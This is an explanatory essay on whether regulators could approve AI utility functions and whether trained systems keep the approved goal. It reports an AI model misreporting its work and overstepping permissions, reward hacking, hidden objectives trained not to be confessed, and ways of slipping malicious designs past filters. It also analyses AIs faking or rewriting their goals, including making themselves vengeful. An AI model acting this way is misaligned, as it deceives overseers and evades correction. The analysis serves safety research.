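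The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the AI moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate from the earlier robot example. Each state's potential enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels. Over a long enough period, all that is left is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the AI does.

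Suppose a hospital AI has γ = 1, so that later points count as much as earlier ones. A patient's state has a potential of 5 if the patient is ill and 0 if the patient is well or the hospital has closed the file. The AI then gets 5 points when a patient falls ill and loses 5 when the patient recovers or the hospital closes the file while the patient is still ill. An inspector who saw that the function awards points for illness would probably reject it, but the AI can't gain by making people ill, because it always loses the same points later.

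The same bonuses no longer cancel if the AI values each step's points 10% less than the previous step's. Making someone ill now earns the AI 5 points, and curing them one step later loses it only 4.5, so it gains half a point from every brief illness it causes. An inspector who approved the bonuses without checking the discount rate would miss this incentive to make people ill.

A malicious function can also look harmless. If an inspector searches for negative weights on the neighbours' welfare, a builder can avoid them by defining "distress" as minus welfare. The function "output plus distress" has only positive weights, but it still makes the plant AI poison the wells.

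The authority could require every function in a standard form, with the worst outcome scored 0 and the best scored 1. Rescaled versions of the same function would then be identical, provided the list of outcomes is short. This doesn't work for programs in general, because there is also no algorithm that can always tell whether two programs behave identically. The authority could instead approve exact texts, or templates with a few numbers for the builder to fill in, but it would then reject many harmless functions only because someone had written them differently.

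### When an approved function can be exploited

A written utility function is usually a proxy for what people want, which nobody has managed to write down completely. The authority might approve a proxy that is close enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when it is safe to optimise a proxy. It compares policies, which are complete rules for what an AI does in each situation. A proxy and the true reward function are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An AI that switched to the policy with the better proxy score would then do worse on the true function.

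One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. The table compares the owner's true values with two proxies, one that counts the attic and bedroom and one that counts only the attic. The last row adds a policy that depends on chance.

| Policy | True value | Attic and bedroom proxy | Attic-only proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
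| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the whole house with probability 1/6, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either definitely cleans or definitely doesn't clean each room. The kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either of the other rooms, so leaving it out can at most make the proxy rank one outcome above another that the owner values equally.

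The proxy stops being safe when the robot can act at random. The owner values a clean kitchen as much as a 1/3 chance of a clean house, but the proxy scores it the same as no chance at all. Any chance between 0 and 1/3, such as 1/6, is therefore a gamble that the proxy scores above the clean kitchen and the owner ranks below it. Such disagreements disappear only if the proxy and the true function equate every policy with the same chance of a clean house, and then they rank all policies in the same order.

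Skalse and colleagues proved a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the AI can follow any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true function does or give them all the same score, unless the true function gives them all the same score. The same holds if only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are considered. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true function and doesn't give every policy the same score.

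An authority can't approve a narrow goal on the grounds that it is a simplified version of human values and can never conflict with them. If the AI's behaviour is unrestricted, a conflict always exists somewhere. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the resulting behaviour before deployment, all of which go beyond checking the utility function.

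The result doesn't show that an AI will find the conflict. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict comes from an unlikely policy that scores badly on the proxy but has very good results. They don't expect, for example, that a robot learning to wash dishes will solve climate change. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

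*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more leniently. An AI counts as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than some existing baseline behaviour, such as typical human driving. An imperfect function could pass this test. But the authority would need some way to measure the true reward and to know what the AI would do with the function.

### What a small error rate lets through

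If proof is infeasible for most designs, the authority could accept a low probability of error. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) discusses the difficulty of proving ethical properties of AI systems and proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead.

Suppose builders submit 10,000 designs, of which 100 are dangerous, and the filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones. On average it rejects 99 of them and approves one. If it also wrongly rejects 1% of the 9,900 safe designs, that is another 99, so half of all its rejections are mistakes. Builders would have some reason to complain, even though the filter judges 99% of designs correctly.

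One dangerous design among almost 10,000 approvals might satisfy the modest version of the proposal, but not the strict one. If the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each of 100 dangerous designs, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To reduce this to 1%, the filter would have to catch about 99.99% of dangerous designs, and even more if a new batch arrived every year.

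These figures assume that builders submit each design once. In practice, a builder whose design fails will probably revise it and resubmit it. Suppose every revision of a dangerous design is still dangerous, and the filter still has an independent 99% chance of catching each one. After 100 attempts, the design has a 63% chance of having been approved. If the builders of all 100 dangerous designs make that many attempts, about 63 of them succeed instead of one, and roughly one approved design in 160 is dangerous.

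Even honest builders can get a malicious design past the filter. Someone who makes small changes until a design passes may believe the last change fixed the problem, when it only made the problem undetectable to the filter. The risk is greater if builders have their own copy of the filter, because they can try a million variations before submitting anything. Melo and colleagues describe the extreme case, a program that contains the filter's code, runs it on itself, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

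The authority could limit resubmissions, keep part of its test secret, or require an explanation of what each revision changes and why. A conservative filter that demands proof is much less vulnerable to retries, since repeated attempts can't produce a valid proof that a dangerous design is safe. Builders could still exploit a bug in the proof checker or a mistake in the authority's definition of "safe".

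### Whether any function deserves approval

The discussion so far has assumed that the authority knows what it is looking for. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no single utility function is an acceptable standard for decisions about human lives. His argument relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. The table illustrates one of these theorems with invented numbers. Any welfare above 0 means a life worth living.

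| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

B seems no worse than A, because the original people are better off and the additional lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it replaces a very unequal distribution with an equal one and raises total welfare. D is better than C, because everyone is better off. But many people would say A is at least as good as D, since a thousand excellent lives are worth more than any number of lives barely worth living. These four judgements can't all be true, because together they imply that A is better than itself.

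Utilities are numbers, and a ranking by numbers can't be circular, so every utility function has to violate at least one of the four judgements. Eckersley thinks smaller versions of the conflict already arise in hospital systems that allocate doctors' time and in weapons that trade some lives off against others. He doesn't think learning values from people would solve the problem, because those people have the same conflicting intuitions. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Michael Huemer, for instance, defends the view that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a view into a powerful system while there is so little agreement about it.

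He recommends giving AI systems uncertain objectives instead. A system could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. In the example, it would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three determine the fourth. It could instead assign a probability to each ranking. Every ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a circle of n + 1 judgements, the minimum is 1/(n + 1).

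Hibbard defends utility functions by arguing that they can express any complete and consistent set of preferences, while incomplete preferences may not identify a best outcome. An AI has to do something even when it can't compare its options. Eckersley acknowledges this difficulty and lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking a person or choosing at random, but considers none of them ideal. Doing nothing can cause deaths if the AI is deciding who gets a hospital bed.

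A filter may also need less agreement than Eckersley's argument implies. People who disagree about A and D can still agree that an AI shouldn't poison wells, and an authority could reject every function that favours poisoning them without ranking all possible populations. The milk-fetching AI never has to compare populations. His argument is stronger for an AI with an open-ended goal, such as governing a health system, because its function depends on questions to which the authority has no agreed answer.

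Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will try to disempower others in almost all cases, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He hasn't proved either conjecture. If they are true, an authority that accepted only complete utility functions would reject some of the safer designs.

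## Whether a trained system has the goal that was approved

Even if the authority approves a utility function, the builder still has to make a machine that pursues it. Most builders today can't write the function directly into the machine, so they train a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The network acts in a sample of situations, the approved function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished system consists of these weights, which need not contain the approved function. The function's scores also cover only the situations in the sample.

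The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the goal the developer supplies poorly represents the intended one. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the AI draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. A filter on utility functions could at best prevent misspecification, because misgeneralisation can happen even when the function is correct.

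### Why training leaves the goal open

Suppose the authority in the chemical plant example has approved a weight of 1 on the neighbours' welfare. The builder trains the AI at plants where dumping the waste adds 2 to output and lowers the neighbours' welfare by 5. An AI that learned the approved weight would always treat the waste, but so would one that learned a weight of 0.5, since any weight above 0.4 is enough at these plants. Both would get perfect scores, and more training at similar plants wouldn't reveal the difference. If the company then installs the AI at a plant where dumping adds 4 to output and does the same harm, only a weight above 0.8 would lead it to treat the waste. The AI with the approved weight would still do so, but the other would dump it.

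A malicious goal can get through in the same way. The vengeful AI described earlier, which cares about its neighbours until one of them wrongs it, would pass if no neighbour wronged it during training.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general version of this argument. The approved function U and another function V are ambiguous on the training cases if the same policies are best for both in every one of those cases. They diverge substantially if there is a case outside training where every policy that is best for V does very badly on U. The lemma concerns a training method that might produce any capable agent that does best on the training cases. If U and V are ambiguous in training and diverge substantially outside it, this method might produce an agent that pursues V. One such agent, used in the proof, is good at pursuing V everywhere. Whatever it does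 in training is also best for U, so its training scores don't distinguish it from an agent that pursues U.

The lemma shows that an AI with perfect scores might not have the approved goal. It doesn't show how often this happens, which people have had to study by experiment. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, which is how the addition network that Turner cites got new sums right.

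### The CoinRun experiment

The classic experiment used small networks that play a video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as part of the first empirical demonstration of the problem. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and there is no other way to score.

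1. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In all of them, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.
2. The agent learned to reach the end of the level reliably, and so collected the coin.
3. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.
4. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

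An inspector would have found nothing wrong with the reward function, which gave points only for collecting coins. But the agent had learned the goal of moving to the right, which earned the same points in training and was apparently easier to learn.

It could also have learned to go to the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. But the small network has two parts, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward to expect from each position. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the two parts had learned different wrong goals. An inspector who took the critic's values for the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

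Watching the agent play could also mislead an inspector. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, compared a standard trained agent with a baseline agent that collected the misplaced coin 55.5% of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, which the paper suggests may just be because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The coin is often on the way, and an inspector who saw the agent pick it up in more than half of the test levels could easily conclude that the agent was after coins.

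In this case the problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate. With a more complicated system, somebody has to think of the wrong goal before they can add training cases that rule it out.

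Sometimes the approved goal doesn't determine which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and a reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't specify which.

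Their last example concerns instrumental goals. An agent could pick up keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had started to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. An AI that found money or computing power useful in every training task might likewise come to value them for their own sake, even if its approved function gave them no value.

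None of these agents learned a malicious goal. An agent would probably learn one by accident only if harming others went along with high scores in training, which Macé and colleagues fear could happen when developers select agents for outscoring their rivals. Most misgeneralised goals would probably be indifferent rather than malicious. That is only slightly reassuring, even to someone who mainly wants to keep out malice, because indifferent goals can also be very dangerous.

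Current systems usually go through several stages of training, each with its own objective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know comparatively little about how such a sequence affects an agent's behavior in unfamiliar situations. The study put agents through more than 100 different training pipelines and tested each on more than 250 new environments, to see whether the goals an agent pursues can be predicted from its training. If such predictions became reliable, an authority could approve training pipelines instead of utility functions. The authority would then have to review every stage in order, including later fine-tuning, which can shift a model's goals again.

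### Measuring the utilities of a finished model

Since an approved training objective doesn't determine the system's goal, the authority could try to measure the goal of the finished system. Langosco and colleagues did this in a very simple 20-by-20 grid world. They compared how probable a path would be if an agent with some goal had produced it with how probable it would be if a fixed rule without a goal had produced it. When an agent headed for the place where its target used to be, the calculation correctly classed it as goal-directed with more than 99.9% probability. The same method gives a probability for each possible goal, which is what an inspector would want. But it requires a sensible starting probability for every goal, and the computation quickly becomes infeasible outside small worlds.

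Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried something more practical with language models. They showed a model two outcomes described in words, asked which it preferred, and repeated this over many pairs and with the order swapped. They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

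P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below z. If x is better by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Fitting the function means finding the averages and variances that best reproduce the choices.

No utility function would fit well if a model's choices went in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, circles occurred less than 1% of the time. More capable models also made more coherent choices. These findings are a point in favour of the filter, since they suggest that a language model can have something like a utility function even though nobody wrote one.

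An authority would not have approved the utility function the researchers found. GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates appeared only when the researchers combined many choices, so an inspector who asked the model a few direct questions about its values could have missed them.

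It's less clear that the numbers describe a goal. They summarise a model's answers to questions, and the model might act differently from its answers when it has a task and tools. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that survey-style measurements of language models' cultural values changed substantially with the format of the questions, and that the models behaved erratically when prompted to take a particular cultural perspective. If a small change of wording also changes a model's utilities, the authority has to decide which wording reveals the real ones.

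The measured utility function also covers only the outcomes that the researchers listed. If an authority asked only about lives, money and politics, it would learn nothing about the model's preferences in other situations, such as the vengeful AI's first quarrel with a neighbour.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change the utilities they found by retraining a model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. The model's political bias fell, including in scenarios that weren't part of the retraining. This method would let a filter repair a model instead of just rejecting it. But the retraining also uses sampled cases, so it has the same weakness as the original training.

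### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers can test more directly whether inspectors could find a bad goal by planting one and having people look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it began to exploit others without being rewarded for doing so. It seemed to have acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, whether or not this helped the user. They also trained it not to reveal this goal.

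Four teams who didn't know what the goal was then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal within three days. They searched the training data, provoked the model into behaviour that revealed the goal, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it didn't find the goal.

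An authority would therefore want the weights and the training data, and builders may not want to hand over either. The exercise was also easier than a real inspection might be. The objective came from documents that described it, so a team could find it by searching the data. A goal that arose by accident, like the CoinRun agent's, would have no such documents. Every team also examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the exercise doesn't show how often inspectors would wrongly conclude that a sound model has one.

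More recent work gives inspectors without inside access a better chance. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) made 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and don't reveal it when asked. They had an AI agent investigate the models with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that needed only the models' replies, although tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped. Several tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent.

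How easily the agent found a behaviour also depended on how the researchers had trained it into the model. Behaviours learned from documents were easier to find than those learned from examples, and more thorough training against confessing made them harder to find. An authority wouldn't know how a model had been trained, and a builder who wanted to hide a goal would presumably choose the method that made it hardest for an audit to detect.

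### Release decisions as a filter

The closest thing to a working filter in 2026 is a developer's decision about whether to release a model, and developers do sometimes decide not to. This differs from the proposal in almost every respect, because the developer usually makes the decision itself, after building the model, and bases it mostly on how the model behaves in tests.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short in tests of whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times didn't accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried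 to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

Neither fault requires malice. An AI that cares only about finishing its task has a reason to skip asking for permission that might be refused, and to keep quiet about a shortcut. OpenAI's tests therefore screen for more than malicious goals, and in this case they stopped a model that a filter for malicious goals alone might well have approved.

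The case also shows why it's hard to specify a model's goals in advance. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from being lazy when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. An authority could approve both "finish the job" and "stay within what the user allowed", and the model's behavior would still depend on how training balanced them.

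A release decision protects the public only from models that the developer wants to release. Mint also reports that many of the known security incidents with AI agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. Over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. The original proposal would protect better against such models if it were enforceable, because it requires approval before anyone builds the system. But nobody can test a trained model's behaviour until the model exists.

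Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month, after similar tests. The company's main alignment test is an automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of how the company ran it on an earlier model, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, one AI model acts as an investigator. It invents users and tool results, and it can rewind a conversation to try another approach. A second model then rates the tested model's behaviour on about 30 scales, for qualities such as safety and honesty.

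Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on this audit, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and it concedes that the testing still has limits. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* reports that in about 2,000 scenarios, the model tried to get round its instructions 85% less often than Opus 5 did. This large improvement would count as progress for the modest version of the filter, which only needs harmful AIs to be rare and weak. But the model still tries sometimes, so it doesn't meet the strict version's requirement of a zero rate.

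No number of sessions could establish a failure rate of zero. If a model fails a fraction p of the time and the sessions are independent, its probability of getting through 2,300 of them without a failure is (1 − p)^2300, which is still about 5% when p is 0.13%. Even a perfect result would therefore be compatible with about 1,300 failures per million uses. The true rate could be lower, because handwritten scenarios are probably harder than ordinary use. But they can't include a situation that nobody thought of, and the CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the right-hand end. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes a pass weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

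Outside testers don't necessarily fill the gap. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether it would dramatically speed up AI research, but did not try to assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which describes the tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". This is a conclusion about the model's risk rather than its goal. The *Risk Report* bases its verdict on the combined claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. This design is more robust than a filter that relies on a single check, but by using it Anthropic also concedes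 that the check isn't enough by itself.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 recalled that the company had rated the alignment risk of its most capable general-access model "very low", and reported no new concerning properties in Opus 5. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, which comes in two versions called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents gave the company information that its earlier tests had not, and a filter that issued permanent approvals could not have used it.

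There is also no fixed line between passing and failing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for a later Anthropic model, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the model's misalignment risk is low. But he thinks such ratings ultimately come down to "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good. Two careful developers could still disagree about whether to release a model after seeing the same data, whereas the proposed filter is supposed to give the same result whoever runs it.

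## When an AI would choose to change its own goal

Even if the finished AI has exactly the goal that the authority approved, it may be able to rewrite its own program, including the part that stores its goal. The approval therefore offers little protection unless the AI leaves that part alone. There is a strong argument that it usually would, but there are exceptions, and in some of them an AI would replace a benign goal with a malicious one.

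### Why an AI would keep its goal

An AI has to use its current goal to decide whether to adopt a new one. Suppose the chemical-plant AI, which has an approved weight of 1 on the neighbours' welfare, could change that weight to −1 tonight. If it did, it would start poisoning the wells tomorrow. Its current utility function gives a day of treating the waste a score of 10 and a day of poisoning the wells a score of −1. Over 100 days, keeping its goal scores 1,000 and changing it scores −100, so the AI keeps its goal. The new function would give each day of poisoning a score of 19, but the AI doesn't use that function to make the choice.

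*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies this reasoning to a self-rewriting program that spends part of its time acting in the world and part searching for proofs about its own code. The program rewrites itself only after proving that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping its current code, including the chance of finding a better rewrite later. It can even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Like a conservative filter judging designs, the program has to reject any improvement that it can't prove is one.

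Omohundro expects almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions, whether or not they use proofs. A change to an AI's goal affects everything it does afterwards. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books but adopts the goal of burning them after an arsonist suggests it. The agent would then work against everything it used to value. An AI that foresees this has reason to study itself closely before making any edit, and to write down its goal clearly so that later versions can't mistake it.

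Omohundro thinks it would be hopeless for an authority to forbid all self-modification by a powerful AI, because the AI would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If it couldn't touch its own code, it could build another machine to do the work. If its designers gave it a revulsion against editing itself, it could write a new program that runs on top of the old one and edit the new program instead.

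An AI also weighs preserving its goal against other things it values. Suppose an upgrade raises the plant's output by 2 whatever the AI does, but has a known probability p of setting the weight on the neighbours to −1. If the upgrade goes well, the AI treats the waste and scores 12. If it goes badly, the AI poisons the wells, an outcome worth 1 under its present utility function. The expected utility is 12 − 11p, which exceeds the 10 it would score without the upgrade as long as p is below about 18%. So a benign AI could knowingly accept a one-in-six chance of becoming malicious in return for a 20% rise in output, without making a mistake by its own standards.

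### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. Each action in the paper's model combines something the AI does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will use from the next step on. The AI can choose any function at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do.

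A "realistic" agent values an action a, taken after a history h, by this formula:

Q(h, a) = E[u_t(h′) + γV_t(h′, π_{t+1})]

Here h′ is the history after the action takes effect, u_t is the agent's present utility function, and γ is the discount rate. V_t is the value, measured by u_t, of everything that follows if the agent then acts on π_{t+1}, the policy that its chosen utility function leads to. The agent predicts what it would do after the change and judges the result by its present goal.

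An "ignorant" agent also judges by its present goal, but it predicts that it will keep acting as planned, however it modifies itself. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. The table shows how each kind of agent would score tomorrow's work if the plant AI could choose among three weights for the neighbours' welfare.

| Weight from tomorrow | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
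|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Change to 0 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Change to −1 | **19** | 10 | −1 |

The hedonistic AI would make itself malicious, because the malicious function gives the highest score. But Everitt and colleagues proved that if it could choose any function, its best option would be one that gives every outcome the maximum score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, this guarantees a total of 10, the most that any agent could get. The AI would then have no reason to prefer treating the waste to poisoning the wells. The researchers suggest that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its score, and it may be hard to stop.

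The ignorant agent provably calculates the same value whether or not it changes itself. It therefore has no reason to change its goal or to avoid changing it, and it might damage its own circuits by accident.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. When the agent considers a new policy, it predicts its behaviour using that policy, and it gives every observation some chance of occurring. If the new policy would act worse, by the original function, after some observation, the agent expects to lose by adopting it and rejects it. Any policy it does adopt is therefore as good as the old one, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

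All three agents could have the same approved utility function, so an authority that examined only the function couldn't tell which kind it was approving. It would also have to examine how the AI predicts and evaluates its own future. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of the two faulty kinds.

Even the realistic agent's guarantee is narrow. It assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, which an agent with limited reasoning often won't. It covers only changes the agent makes itself, not those made by hackers, creators or faulty hardware. It also allows the agent to tamper with its inputs. Such a chess-playing AI wouldn't rewrite its goal, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it would alter the chess program to report false victories. And the theorem concerns only situations that the agent's own choices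 can lead to. A new policy could include the rule "if the waste has been dumped, poison the wells", because an AI that never dumps waste loses nothing by adopting that rule. If a fault or an intruder dumped the waste, the AI would then poison the wells.

A further assumption, modification independence, is that the agent's utility functions and its beliefs about the world do not depend on the changes it makes to itself. Under this assumption, the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. This is reasonable as long as nobody can look inside the agent.

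### When a different goal serves the old one better

Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because an AI has to store its utility function physically. One is a function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the AI for the time during which its stored function is zero. He considers this too obscure for anyone to build. Another is a function so large that the AI deletes parts it doesn't expect to need, which he also thinks unlikely. Such a deletion could still turn a benign goal into an indifferent one. If all the plant's neighbours moved away and the AI deleted the term for their welfare to save memory, it would give no weight to the welfare of a family that moved in later.

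The third and more important exception, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that an AI may be able to deter attacks by adding a term to its utility function that values retribution and showing the new function to potential attackers. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds some less hostile bargains. A system that has run out of money might accept payment to promote an advertiser's products, and one that has committed crimes might add respect for the law to its goals to avoid being locked up.

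In each bargain, others treat the AI differently because of its goal, so modification independence fails. The AI benefits from changing its goal only if it needs something from them, so an AI too powerful for anyone to threaten has no reason to do so. The others must also be able to see at least part of the goal. If it could avoid detection, an AI would do better to fake the change, or to hide a mechanism that restored its old goal later. Its partners would know this and ask for evidence that is hard to fake.

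Some of these changes would be welcome. An indifferent AI that people could still switch off might change its goal to include their welfare, if it expected them to notice if it only pretended to care. It would then have no reason to change back, even after it became too powerful to switch off. So even if the orthogonality thesis is right about which goals an AI could have, a clever AI might not keep the goal it started with when others are watching it closely.

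Bargaining can also give an AI a reason to change its goal, with less attractive effects. Suppose two AIs must agree on how to divide ten hours of computing time, and neither gets any otherwise. If one visibly rewrites its goal so that any share below seven hours counts as a disaster, the other will settle for three, since three is better than none. If both do this, they cannot agree, so they and the people who depend on them get nothing.

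An AI could also protect itself from blackmail by adding a large penalty for giving in to its goal, since a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening a victim who won't give in. But it would need a definition that separates blackmail from an ordinary refusal to trade. With a careless definition, an AI running a hospital might treat a supplier's demand for payment as extortion and let the hospital go without medicine.

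### From a benign goal to a malicious one

Retribution is the clearest case of a benign AI choosing to become malicious. If a rival company sabotaged the chemical plant, the AI would lose 100 units of utility by its present function, and retaliating would lose it another 80, partly because it cares about the rival's staff. Suppose the rival can see that the AI wouldn't retaliate and has a 50% chance of attacking, so the AI's expected loss is 50. If the AI visibly made itself vengeful and this cut the chance to 5%, its expected loss would fall to 0.05 × 180, or 9, so by its own benign standards it should make the change.

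How dangerous the new goal is depends on how the AI writes it. If the AI gives itself a bonus for harming an attacker, it will retaliate only if the bonus is above 80. If the bonus is above 180, the AI would rather be attacked and retaliate than be left in peace, so it has a reason to provoke an attack. A penalty of more than 80 for leaving an attack unanswered would deter the rival just as well without making the AI want to be attacked. A careful AI would probably choose the penalty, which makes it value carrying out its threat rather than the harm itself, though the two goals would look almost the same to the rival's staff.

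A goal can also turn malicious through a series of mergers. Suppose one AI cares only about the neighbours' welfare and another only about output. Working separately, they expect welfare of 6 and output of 6. If both adopt the goal "output plus welfare", they can trust each other and expect 10 of each, which is better by both original goals. Later they meet a powerful AI that values output and hates the neighbours. It offers to work with them if they adopt "output minus welfare", which would bring output of 40 and welfare of −10. That outcome is worth 30 under their merged goal, and carrying on as they are is worth 20, so they accept. The AI that once cared only about the neighbours now has the goal of harming them, even though each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time.

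The AI could have guarded against this by adding a condition to the merged function that ruled out any further change that was worse by its original goal. The condition would have blocked the second deal, but it might also have prevented the first, because an ally has less reason to trust an AI that can still reject changes based on its old goal. Schmidhuber argues that his machine is safe from destructive later changes because its proof that a rewrite is useful must account for all the rewrites that might follow. This helps only on average. If the chance of meeting the hostile AI was small enough, merging was still the right bet, even though it turned out badly.

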